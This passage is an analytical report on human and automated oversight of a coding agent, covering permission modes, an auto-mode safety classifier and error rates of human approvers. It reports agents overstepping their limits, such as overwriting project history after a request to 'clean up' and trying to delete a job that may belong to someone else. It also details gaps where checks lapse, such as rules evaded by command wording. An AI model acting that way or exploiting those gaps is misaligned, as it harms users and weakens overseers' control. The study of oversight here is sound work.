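Disabling broad allow-rules in manual mode would satisfy both invariants. It would also bring back the prompts that people created those rules to avoid, and some people might then switch to bypass mode. Anthropic reports that prompt fatigue was already pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing checks before the company adopted auto mode.

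Users can fix part of the problem by adding an ask-rule for Python commands, which takes priority over the allow-rule in both auto and manual mode. However, whether an ask-rule applies depends on how the agent words the command. Anthropic warns that a rule written for `git push`, which sends changes to a shared server, does not match the same operation with an extra option in the middle. A user who has allowed all shell commands would get no prompt for that version in manual mode.

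The `classifyAllShell` setting can widen the gap in checking between auto mode and other modes. In auto mode, it suspends every shell allow-rule, including narrow ones, so the classifier checks more commands. The setting has no effect in other modes, so leaving auto mode removes the check from more commands than it would with the setting off.

The simplest fix is to delete the broad rule. Claude Code's setup tool for auto mode offers to do this, but only for rules in the user's personal settings file, so a rule saved in a project's own settings would remain.

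### How common are the ingredients?

Many users have the kind of rule the example depends on. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had manually created a Bash allow-rule, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run scripts in languages such as Python.

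It is unclear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who created a rule. In the first case, 48% of users have a broad rule, so almost everyone with an allow-rule has a broad one. In the second, about 24% of users have one. Even the lower figure is large, and it dates from two months before auto mode became the default on some plans. By late November auto mode was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, so more people with broad rules now start in auto mode and can lose the classifier's check by leaving it.

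Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Most people who start a session that way presumably know that they will see few prompts, but they may not know that it also changes plan mode. In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, the agent still has instructions not to edit anything while planning, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code does not enforce them. If the agent tries to edit a file, the edit goes ahead without a prompt.

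"Plan mode on" can therefore mean two things, depending on how the session started. This resembles the stored altitude in Rushby's second autopilot, except that the user chose the setting and could remember it.

A person who supervises a session from a phone has a worse display of its mode. As of September, the app's mode menu never showed when a session on the user's own computer was in bypass mode. If the user switched to bypass mode at the computer, the menu did not change, so the phone could still show "Manual". According to Anthropic, some remotely controlled sessions did not report their mode at all before version 2.1.202. That older problem affected only the label, and prompts still followed the session's real mode.

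### What is different about an agent?

An autopilot in vertical speed mode does one thing, so a pilot who knows the mode can predict what it will do. A user who knows that a coding agent is in auto mode can predict much less, because the agent chooses its own actions and whether each one runs depends on how another AI model interprets the conversation.

Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed change was not consent to overwrite the project's history. The state machine can establish that a check takes place, but not what the verdict will be.

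Users can also set limits in ordinary language. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments. Claude Code doesn't store this limit as a rule, so the classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check. When a conversation gets long, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost. The classifier may then stop blocking deployments even though the mode hasn't changed, and the user may still believe that nothing will go live without their review. Anthropic recommends a deny-rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

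The product also changes quickly. In September, auto mode's classifier decided whether a command could delete a user's whole home folder. By late November, Claude Code asked the user instead, and in the terminal it refused the command if nobody responded within two minutes. A user who had learned the September rules correctly would have had an outdated mental model by late November.

A supervisor might also lose track of the mode of a subagent, an additional agent that Claude Code starts to handle part of a task. A developer can specify a permission mode in a subagent's definition, but auto mode ignores it, so someone who specified manual mode might wrongly expect the subagent to ask before acting. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks the task before the subagent starts, each action it takes, and its final report. The classifier checks the task first because the main agent's instructions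 look to the subagent like messages from the user, so everything in them seems authorised.

The classifier also has incomplete information. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's commands but leaves out the commands' output. According to Anthropic, if an agent looked up a project and found that it was public, the classifier would not receive that result. It would continue to treat the project as private unless the project's name and host or something else in the conversation suggested otherwise. Rushby needed two state machines, but an equivalent analysis here would need separate models of what the user, the main agent, each subagent and the classifier believe.

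### Do users hold the wrong picture?

Anthropic's figures don't show how many people believe manual mode is the strictest, or how often someone leaves auto mode with a broad rule saved. The study of 36 overseers described earlier tested whether they could find defects, not whether they understood modes.

The incidents that Anthropic describes mostly involve confusion about scope rather than mode. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. Even a user who knew which mode the session was in could have been surprised by this.

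Sarter and Woods's test of airline pilots suggests a direct way to find out whether supervisors lose track of the mode. Researchers could show experienced users a session in auto mode with a saved Python rule and ask what will happen to the next Python command after they press Shift+Tab. Developers of coding agents could also count how often a session leaves auto mode and then runs a command under a rule that auto mode had suspended. That count would be the denominator for a human error probability.

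## How do engineers put a number on human error?

Serious accidents are scarce, so nuclear engineers rarely have counts of errors and opportunities for error in the situations that worry them most. Instead, they use human reliability analysis, which estimates a person's chance of failing from a description of the task and the working conditions. Boring cites a 2009 review that found 39 such methods. Many borrow from Swain's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

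THERP reached its final form in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which completed Swain and Guttmann's earlier draft. The handbook contains estimated error probabilities for power plant tasks and methods for combining them. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to carry out such an analysis as part of a plant's wider risk assessment.

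### One approval, step by step

The analyst first defines the failure. For example, when a reviewer checks a coding agent's proposed command to delete a database, the failure is approving the command if the database is live.

Next, the analyst lists what the reviewer has to do and looks for the most similar tasks in THERP's tables. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, quote several values that could serve here:

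| What the reviewer must do | Similar error in THERP | Basic probability | With a heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check which database the command names | Leaving out a step when there is no written procedure | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Read the name correctly | Misreading a digital indicator | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Press "reject" | Activating the wrong control in a clearly marked group | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The last column adjusts for conditions. THERP doubles the error probability of a skilled person with a heavy workload, and this reviewer has a long queue of prompts.

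The final step is to combine the numbers in an event tree, a diagram that splits into success and failure at each step. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and then adds up the paths that end in failure:

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check and approves | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Checks, but misreads the name and approves | 0.9 × 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| Checks and reads correctly, but presses the wrong key | 0.9 × 0.998 × 0.002 | 0.0018 |
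| Rejects the command | 0.9 × 0.998 × 0.998 | 0.8964 |

The miss probability is about 0.104, and nearly all of it comes from the skipped check, so a better reject button would barely reduce it. With a short written checklist, THERP's basic error probability for the first step falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the miss probability under the same workload falls to about 0.006. This assumes that the reviewer uses the checklist, which is doubtful after approving forty harmless commands in a row.

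The tree treats the steps as independent. THERP also has equations for cases where one failure makes the next more likely. These equations matter more when a second person checks the first person's work.

The analogies are a bigger weakness, because an operator reading an indicator knows which number to look at, while a reviewer has to find the database's name in a long command. The tree also omits the case where the reviewer reads the name correctly but believes it belongs to a test copy. An analyst could add a branch for this, but would have to guess its probability.

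### Fewer steps, more conditions

A full THERP analysis takes considerable training and time. The NRC therefore sponsored simpler methods, including SPAR-H, which first appeared in 1995 and took its current form in 2005. Its analysts don't look up individual steps. They start from one of two nominal probabilities, meaning values for ordinary conditions: 0.01 for "diagnosis", which covers all the thinking from noticing to deciding, and 0.001 for "action", such as pressing a button. They then multiply by the effects of eight performance shaping factors. Boring and Blackman give these multipliers for diagnosis:

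| Factor | Worse than nominal | Better than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate 10; inadequate means certain failure | Extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | High 2; extreme 5 | None |
| Complexity | Moderate 2; high 5 | Obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low 10 | High 0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor 5; incomplete 20; not available 50 | Designed to aid diagnosis 0.5 |
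| Displays and controls | Poor 10; missing or misleading 50 | Good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded 5; unfit means certain failure | None |
| Work processes | Poor 2; good planning and communication absent or weak | Good 0.8 |

Most of the multipliers for action are the same, but the one for low experience is 3 instead of 10, and the one for poor work processes is 5 instead of 2.

The same reviewer has no written procedure (50) and a heavy workload, which SPAR-H treats as high stress (2). The combined multiplier is 100, so the simple product is 0.01 × 100 = 1, a certain miss. Larger multipliers would give impossible probabilities. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, prescribe a correction for those cases, where N is the nominal probability and C is the product of the multipliers:

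**HEP = N·C / (N·(C − 1) + 1)**

HEP stands for human error probability. The formula in effect multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. For the reviewer, N = 0.01, so the odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 100 gives 100 to 99, which is a probability of 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50.

Correcting only the results above 1 could make worse conditions appear safer. A multiplier of 80 would give an uncorrected 0.8, while a multiplier of 200 would give a corrected 0.67. Using the formula throughout avoids this.

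The chance of pressing the wrong key is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. Whaley and colleagues combine the two parts by adding them and subtracting their product, which leaves the total at about 0.50. THERP gave 0.104 for the same reviewer under the same conditions, even though most of SPAR-H's numbers come from THERP.

Judging how much time is available changes the result far more. SPAR-H compares the time available with the time the task requires, so an approval prompt that stays open all night gives the reviewer "expansive" time, which has a multiplier of 0.01. This reduces C from 100 to 1 and the miss probability from 0.50 to 0.01. Extra time is valuable in a reactor accident, where the plant's condition determines the deadline, but a reviewer at an approval prompt decides how long to look and may take two seconds however long the agent would have waited.

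Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. If a command is hard to read and therefore takes longer, the analyst should adjust for complexity or for time, whichever is the main problem. Applying SPAR-H to each step of a THERP tree carries a similar risk, since the analyst could penalise one tired reviewer for fatigue three times. Herberger and Boring caution that SPAR-H's numbers, which analysts normally apply to whole tasks, may not be valid for subtasks.

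### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman traced where the multipliers came from because the official documents did not clearly explain them. Many come from THERP, but the developers filled gaps with expert judgement. The multipliers for better-than-nominal conditions have no direct link to data. Some values changed between editions. For example, the multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50.

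The developers took the multiplier of 50 for a missing or misleading display from THERP's estimate for a manual control that works against a strong convention, such as a switch that turns the opposite way from what people expect. They then applied the same multiplier to diagnosis. An analyst who uses it for a prompt that hides a folder name is therefore relying on an estimate made for manual controls.

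Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not multiply and may not be independent. They defend SPAR-H as a useful way to organise and compare human contributions to risk, but say that it does not guarantee valid estimates.

### Working backwards from a measured miss rate

Anthropic's paid testers had a miss rate of 86.4%, far above SPAR-H's nominal 1% for diagnosis. The formula can be solved for the multiplier that would connect the two:

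**C = (0.864 / 0.136) × (0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 630**

Several sets of conditions come close. Extreme stress, high complexity, poor procedures and degraded fitness each have a multiplier of 5, for a combined multiplier of 625 and a predicted miss rate of 0.863. This match is meaningless because Whaley and colleagues associate extreme stress with a feeling of threat to one's body, self-esteem or professional status, which hardly describes a paid tester reading commands. Having no procedure and a poor display gives a combined multiplier of 500 and a predicted miss rate of 0.835. That sounds more plausible, but anyone who already knows the miss rate can find a combination that fits it.

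SPAR-H's starting value of 0.01 deserves more suspicion than the multipliers. It comes from a THERP estimate for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event and alarms to alert them that something is wrong. An approval prompt looks much the same whether the command is harmless or disastrous, so the reviewer must first suspect a problem.

A reviewer does a job closer to that of a checker who inspects someone else's work. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker misses an error in routine work 10% of the time with written materials and 20% without them. The choice of starting value changes the multiplier needed to reach 0.864:

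| Starting value | N | C needed |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H's value for diagnosis | 0.01 | about 630 |
| THERP's suggested general value | 0.03 | about 205 |
| Checking with written materials | 0.1 | about 57 |
| Checking without written materials | 0.2 | about 25 |

Picking a more suitable task removes a large part of the discrepancy, but the rest is still large. A designer who had used the checker's 20% error rate to plan an approval protocol would have expected the testers to stop four of every five dangerous commands, but they stopped fewer than one in seven.

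### What later methods changed

Jeremy Williams developed HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, in the UK in the 1980s. It replaced THERP's long tables with a few generic task types and 38 "error-producing conditions". It also lets the analyst apply part of a condition's effect:

**multiplier = (maximum effect − 1) × share that applies + 1**

A shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11. If the analyst thinks 40% of this effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. This is more flexible than SPAR-H's fixed levels, but two analysts can easily choose different percentages.

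ATHEANA, which the NRC published in its full form in 2000, shifted the analyst's task to finding situations that would make a wrong action seem right, particularly ones that depart from the expected course of an accident. Experts then estimate the probabilities directly. An analyst applying this method to approvals would ask when a sensible reviewer would approve a disastrous action. For example, the reviewer might approve a cleanup command that is correct except that a saved setting points it at the live database. An analyst using SPAR-H would have no particular reason to think of this case.

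The NRC's more recent method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), groups failures by mental function: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The version for routine risk assessments also calculates the chance of running out of time separately from the chance of an error when there is enough time. For an approval prompt, this separation would keep the generous deadline from offsetting a poor display in the error estimate. The grouping by function would also distinguish a reviewer who overlooks the database's name from one who misunderstands it.

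### Testing the predictions in simulators

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions with the performance of real operators. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated emergencies at the Halden reactor project in Norway, and about a dozen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how the crews would do. In one emergency, a crew had to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. One of the 14 crews took too long in the ordinary version, and 7 did in a harder version where a second fault hid the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak.

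The analysts were generally better at recognising which tasks would be hard than at estimating how often crews would fail. Their estimates for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more, and several methods underestimated failure rates on the hardest tasks. However, 14 crews are too few to test small probabilities. Even if no crew had failed a task, the true failure rate could have been as high as 19%, so the study could not distinguish a good estimate of 0.001 from a bad one of 0.01.

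Most teams in the Norwegian study used different methods, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analyst caused a disagreement. The follow-up at a US plant's training simulator addressed this by assigning more than one team to each method. Teams using the same method still reached noticeably different estimates, partly because they had different ideas of what the crew would find difficult. The same could happen with approvals, where one analyst might count the lack of a deadline in the reviewer's favour and another might ignore it.

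Newer databases address the shortage of data. The NRC's SACADA collects results from operators' simulator training, and South Korea's HuREX project extracts error rates from simulator records. Both can count successes as well as failures, unlike accident reports. They should improve the estimates for control rooms, but they contain no data on developers approving commands.

### Does a task have an error probability at all?

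Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies safety, objects to attaching an error probability to a task. He argues that people succeed and fail for the same reason, because they constantly adapt to their circumstances, and that others call an action an "error" only once they know the outcome. He therefore expects the circumstances to predict performance better than the task does. In CREAM, his 1998 method, the analyst first judges how much control the person has over the situation. The probability of failure is between 0.000005 and 0.01 with the most control, and between 0.1 and 1 with the least.

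Boring defends the practitioners, arguing that the older methods are less naive than their critics suggest. Swain and Guttmann discussed thinking, context and wrongly performed actions in THERP, and later methods expanded on this. Boring adds that risk assessments need some estimate of how often people will fail. Leaving it out would in practice mean treating the person as perfect or as useless.

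The reply justifies having a number, but it does not show that a table can supply the right one. In the example, the reviewer's estimated error probability fell from 0.50 to 0.01 because of one debatable judgement about time. Hollnagel's ranges reflect this uncertainty better, but a range from 0.1 to 1 does little to help someone decide whether to keep a human in an approval protocol.

### Extending the methods to people who work with AI

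*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) considers where an AI system would fit in the existing methods. An analyst could count it as part of the display, as a source of complexity or as a reason for more training, or even under teamwork if people came to treat it as a colleague. However, nobody chose the existing multipliers with such systems in mind. An analysis would also quickly become outdated if the AI kept changing.

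Skogstad and colleagues are most worried about supervisors who almost never have to act, and warn that it would be easy to overestimate their reliability. As the AI improves, these people may trust it more, practise less and respond more slowly, until they are no longer really supervising. The decline is gradual, so there is no obvious point at which an analyst would change a rating from "nominal" to "poor".

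Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* applies a newer method, Phoenix, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. A faulty sensor caused software on the Boeing 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Phoenix combines a tree of the crew's required responses with a network linking each failure to its causes. The analysis identified 13 human failures: 9 in carrying out actions, 3 in making decisions and 1 in gathering information. Stress and poor attention raised the estimated probability of error in one action, holding the control column, from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

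Jafarli and Al-Douri consider the low error estimates for two of the tasks reasonable because the crew succeeded at them. That is weak support, since one success is compatible with almost any error rate and the researchers already knew how the flight ended. The software was simple automation that reacted to a sensor, and they leave the ways an AI system might fail, and the probabilities of those failures, to future work.

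Much other research uses AI to improve the analysis of human error instead of analysing people who oversee AI. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that check data from wearable devices and control interfaces for signs of fatigue, stress or overload. In SPAR-H, such a system could replace the analyst's guess about fitness for duty with a measurement. Someone would still have to find out how many additional dangerous commands a reviewer approves when tired.

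### Measuring the reviewers directly

Developers of approval protocols can measure human error more easily than nuclear engineers can. Neither group can wait for enough real disasters to estimate an error rate, but the developers' reviewers answer prompts all day, and testing them takes little effort. A developer can plant dangerous-looking commands among the real ones, make sure they cannot run, and count how many the reviewer approves.

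The number of planted cases needed depends on the claim. If a reviewer's true miss probability is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss probability that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level:

**upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n**

Thirty cases without a miss show that a reviewer's miss rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss, because a reviewer with a 1% miss rate would miss none of 300 cases about 5% of the time. One miss raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628.

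It takes far fewer planted commands to discover that a reviewer is unreliable than to show that one is reliable. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 1%, SPAR-H's nominal value, would miss three or more of ten planted commands in only about one in 9,000 tests. A developer who saw that result could reject the nominal value after a single test.

The limit applies only to the kinds of danger in the test. A reviewer who catches 300 deletions may still approve the upload of an access token. Pooling results across a team can also hide individual differences. If 19 reviewers never miss and one misses 20% of the time, the team's average miss rate is 1%, but that one reviewer still approves one in five of the dangerous actions they see.

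Planting cases more often speeds up the measurement but can make it less realistic. If one prompt in 100 is a planted case, collecting 300 cases takes 30,000 prompts. Planting one in ten would reduce this to 3,000, but people who see danger that often may check more carefully than they would in ordinary work, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

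## Why do reviewers catch less when dangers are rare and sessions are long?

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Tiredness and boredom cause some of the extra misses, but others would happen even if the reviewer stayed alert and weighed all the consequences correctly.

### What an ideal reviewer would miss

In signal detection theory, a reviewer's miss rate depends on two separate factors: how well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, and how suspicious an action has to look before the reviewer stops it.

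Suppose each action arouses some level of suspicion, x, in the reviewer. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and on d′ ("d-prime") for dangerous ones. d′ is the reviewer's sensitivity. When it is 0, the two kinds of action look the same, and when it is 2, a dangerous action arouses more suspicion than a harmless one in about 92% of pairs. The reviewer stops every action above some threshold, and raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

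The best threshold depends on the base rate, p, and on the cost of each kind of error. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should stop an action when

**(chance of x if dangerous) / (chance of x if harmless) > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)**

The left-hand side is the strength of the evidence for danger, and the right-hand side is the strength required. For bell curves, the threshold is x = d′/2 + ln(required strength) / d′.

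In the running example, 2 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. Suppose that d′ = 2 and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the same ratio as in Turan's penalties. The required strength is (0.998 / 0.002) × (1 / 50), or about 10, which puts the threshold at 2.15. Dangerous actions average only 2, so fewer than half of them exceed it. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Base rate | Required strength | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
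|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 97% | 44% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 74% | 9% |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in every row. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, the ideal reviewer in the running example loses about 72 units per 1,000 actions, 56 from misses and 16 from false alarms. Approving everything would lose 100 units. A reviewer who kept the threshold from the first row would catch almost every danger but lose more than 800 units to false alarms.

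These results depend heavily on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a ratio of 50 may be far too low for a live database. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the ideal reviewer catches 91% of the dangerous actions but also stops 26% of the harmless ones, which few users would tolerate. Better sensitivity reduces both errors. With d′ = 3 and a ratio of 50, the reviewer would catch 77% of the dangerous actions and stop only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A prompt that clearly shows which database a command will delete could therefore help more than an instruction to be careful.

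### Rare targets in baggage and mammograms

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used a simulated baggage search to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

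The effect of rarity also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening workload over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% in the session. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, but the radiologists may have been more careful in the session because they knew they were in a study. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, which is close to the base rate in the running example.

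Most of the evidence suggests that reviewers catch less when dangers are rare because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required stronger evidence before reporting one, and the average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The average change in sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

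The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the larger, more precise studies found smaller shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few experiments used base rates below 1%, so applying the result to an agent that proposes one dangerous action in 500 requires extrapolation.

The formula implies that reviewers should be more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare, but this does not mean that people choose the right threshold. An ideal reviewer would offset the low base rate if a miss were harmful enough. The radiologists had good reason to regard a missed cancer as very harmful, yet they still missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare.

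Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every search whether they had been right. With rare targets, most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. In some other tasks, where people sort items into categories without feedback, they do the opposite and stretch a category to include milder cases as examples of it become rarer. Reviewers who rarely see a dangerous command might similarly start to reject commands they once considered safe. Studies of visual search without feedback have not reliably found this reversal.

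Approval prompts fall somewhere in between. Nobody tells users whether their verdicts were correct, but users usually see the work continue after an approval and could easily take that as confirmation, which would raise the threshold.

### Time on task and wandering attention

The classic evidence on long sessions comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied why radar operators missed signals. In experiments published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. This drop in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

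Researchers have since disagreed about whether the decrement reflects lower sensitivity or a higher threshold. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani reported in 2021 that both contribute, along with lapses in which the person does not attend to the display at all. Mackworth's signals also vanished within a second or so, so a brief lapse would make a watcher miss a double step. An approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, so a reviewer can look back at it after a lapse if they have not already pressed the key.

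Lapses may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

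People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and raised more false alarms. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, since a higher threshold for reporting a target would have reduced false alarms. In several statistical comparisons, the target's rarity added little once the model included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, because their evidence against one was weak and two decades of other research support it. The study relied on people's reports of their own attention and did not control who became distracted, so it does not prove that mind wandering caused the misses.

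The right design depends on why a reviewer misses a danger. A reviewer with a high threshold for flagging commands reads the command and decides that it is probably fine. A distracted reviewer may not take it in at all, and telling them that mistakes are serious will help only if it makes them read.

### Complacency about a reliable machine

In a related 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They were also supposed to notice when the system failed to respond to an engine fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed only about a third of these failures, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They noticed nearly all of them when monitoring was their only task.

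In a 2010 review of this and later research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. Coding agents create these conditions because their users often have other work to do, and the prompts interrupt it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this research on the grounds that a person who seldom checks a reliable machine may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will then miss some failures through bad luck. A low detection rate alone therefore does not show complacency. Researchers also have to compare how often people check with how often they ought to. The ideal reviewer above, for example, misses 56% of the dangers without being complacent.

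A field experiment suggests that better AI can reduce people's effort even in paid professional work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés and varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

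### One dangerous command in a coding session

The most direct evidence about approval prompts comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

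Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it caused no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

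With this many testers, chance alone probably moved the overall figure by no more than about two percentage points. Even early in a session, the testers did worse than the 20% minimum in Turan's model.

It is harder to say why they missed so much. Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, and without that number a high threshold is indistinguishable from poor sensitivity:

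| If testers rejected this share of harmless commands | Their d′ would be |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

In the first row, the testers could tell dangerous commands from safe ones fairly well but needed overwhelming evidence before rejecting one. In the last row, they rejected commands at random. Inattention could also produce this result, because testers who read only 31% of the prompts, and judged those as well as the ideal reviewer in the running example, would catch about 13.6% of the dangers.

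The decline during a session is ambiguous for the same reason. A drop from 17% to 5% could mean the threshold rose by about 0.7 standard deviations, or that sensitivity fell by the same amount. If false alarms started at 3%, the higher threshold would reduce them to about 0.5%, while the lower sensitivity would leave them unchanged. Future experiments could settle this by also recording verdicts on harmless commands.

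Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Someone who has answered 50 prompts may be a faster and less careful worker than someone who has answered five. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was random. The decline fits the older research on long sessions, but its size is uncertain.

The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not protecting their own code and faced no penalty for a miss. With no penalty for a miss, the formula's ideal threshold is infinite, so the best policy is to approve everything. Developers working on their own projects would probably do better, partly because they know which files and databases matter. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also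 clearly dangerous, while real dangers can be much subtler.

The company that paid for the experiment sells Claude Code and used the result to explain why automated review was becoming the default. An outside vendor ran the sessions and the main outcome is a simple count, which limited the room to interpret the result favourably. But the choice of commands and working conditions could have favoured the classifier, and an independent replication with developers on real projects would be more convincing. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve an obviously dangerous command when it appears without warning among routine ones, but weaker evidence that the miss rate in ordinary use is close to 86%.

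Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click reflexively. The approval rate alone does not establish this, because even the ideal reviewer in the running example would approve 98.3% of the actions. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code presents for approval is more informative. It shows that users do not approve everything, and they may read plans more closely because plans more often need changing.

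There is also some evidence from real work. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. So people with something at stake do let serious harm through. The figure is not a miss rate, because it leaves out dangerous actions that users stopped and sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

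### When is reading the command worth the effort?

A reviewer who gains nothing from careful reading may reasonably skip it. Suppose that a reviewer earns a bonus for stopping a dangerous action. Reading carefully pays only if

**bonus × p × gain in detection > cost of the effort**

Suppose that careful reading takes 50 cents' worth of a reviewer's time and raises the chance of catching a danger from 5% to 65%. If one action in ten is dangerous, a bonus of just over $8 for each danger caught makes careful reading worthwhile. If one in 500 is dangerous, the bonus must be about $417, and if one in 5,000 is, about $4,170. The bonus has to rise in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of actions that are dangerous.

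Avoiding a loss can also serve as the "bonus". Unlike the testers, a developer who would lose a week's work if a command deleted the wrong folder has good reason to read the command, even without extra pay.

As AI becomes more reliable, a firm has to pay more to keep people checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways a firm might rationally respond: limit its use of the AI, stop paying for oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

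*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a broader one. In the paper's model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability p, and a person chooses how much effort to spend on checking it. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, but is a greater burden on the person. The employer cannot see the effort and pays according to whether the final answers are correct. The person knows p and cares only about pay and effort.

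If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort provably grows at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate rules, such as a prize for a perfect record, may slow this growth, but the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

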